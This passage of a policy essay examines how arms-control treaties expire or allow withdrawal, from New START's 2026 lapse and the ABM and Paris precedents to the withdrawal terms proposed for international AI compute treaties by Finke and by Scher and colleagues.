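New START capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, and the missiles and bombers carrying them at 700, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). It took effect in 2011 for ten years and allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement ready.

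Russia had offered in September 2025 to keep to the main limits for another year, though without verification, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. A week after the expiry, the Russian foreign minister said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. An American official denied that any informal agreement existed, RFE/RL reported.

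The United States had reasons to want different terms, since the treaty left out Russia's large stock of short-range nuclear weapons and did not include China, whose arsenal was growing quickly. Expiry freed the United States from a treaty it considered outdated but did not produce the new one it wanted. China said the two larger powers should reduce their arsenals first. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, warned the Senate that Russia might be able to add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States if the limits broke down. In November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Xi and Putin had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but such a statement sets no limits on their arsenals.

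If an AI treaty expired this way, the state with the most spare chips would probably benefit. A follower with 20 units of computing power might dislike a ceiling, but it would be worse off if the ceiling lapsed and a leader with 100 units could use them all. An expiry clause helps weaker states only if the stronger ones also want the treaty to continue.

### Leaving early

Most arms treaties let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The state judges this for itself, so a tribunal could check little more than whether it gave proper notice. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 after six months' notice, and Russia abandoned START II, a treaty on multiple-warhead missiles, the next day. When one party leaves a two-state treaty this way, the other can do little except respond in kind.

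Notice periods delay withdrawal but do not prevent it. Parties to the Paris Agreement could not give notice for the first three years, and withdrawal takes effect at least a year after notice, yet the United States has left twice. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is stricter because it keeps a departing state bound while that state is fighting a war.

Finke chose a four-month notice period for AI because that is the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far, so members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outside state that started building one. Most of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied in 2010 require more notice, and his figure is at the 28th percentile. The weakness of a short period is that it also applies when a member wants to start a race itself. A country that already has large data centres for running models needs no construction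 time, and its rivals would have only four months to prepare. If no outside state could develop frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. He cites the relative success of the Washington treaty, though that treaty allowed any party to end it after a fixed period.

Scher and colleagues want to make withdrawal difficult. Under Article XV of the report draft, a withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice and use that time to help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI. It must place all clusters larger than 16 H100 chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment under control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently unusable. If the state later tries to build superintelligence, other parties may still take Protective Actions against it, including military ones. Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty that goes this far. They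 want to avoid a repeat of North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006 despite the pressure on it.

The duty to give up chips would entrench the treaty's terms, especially for smaller members. Suppose Brazil joins with 20 units of computing power and buys another 20 as a member. If it leaves, it loses all 40, but if it had never joined, it could have kept the first 20. The United States and China would know that Brazil had too much to lose by leaving, so they could ignore its complaints. They could also amend the treaty without its consent. A member of the Montreal Protocol that dislikes an adjustment can at least leave and keep its factories. When governments founded the United Nations in 1945, they likewise recorded that a member could withdraw if an amendment it had rejected changed its obligations.

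The same duty would restrain the United States and China much less. Each would still sit on the Council during its notice period and could block arrangements for its own chips. If it then refused to destroy them, no other country could easily force it to. Scher and colleagues mention ways to enforce the duty between the two powers, such as switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, but their draft does not require them.

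Some penalty for leaving is reasonable, since a state could otherwise buy chips on the treaty's favourable terms and use them to race. The treaty could require a departing state to give up only the chips it bought as a member, and pay the state for them. American nuclear export agreements contain a comparable right to demand material back if the buyer abandons international inspections. But chips last only a few years, so Brazil would eventually have bought nearly all of its chips as a member. The treaty could instead let a departing state keep its chips if it let inspectors keep monitoring them and obeyed the training ceiling in force when it left. Brazil could then reject later amendments without gaining the freedom to train larger models.
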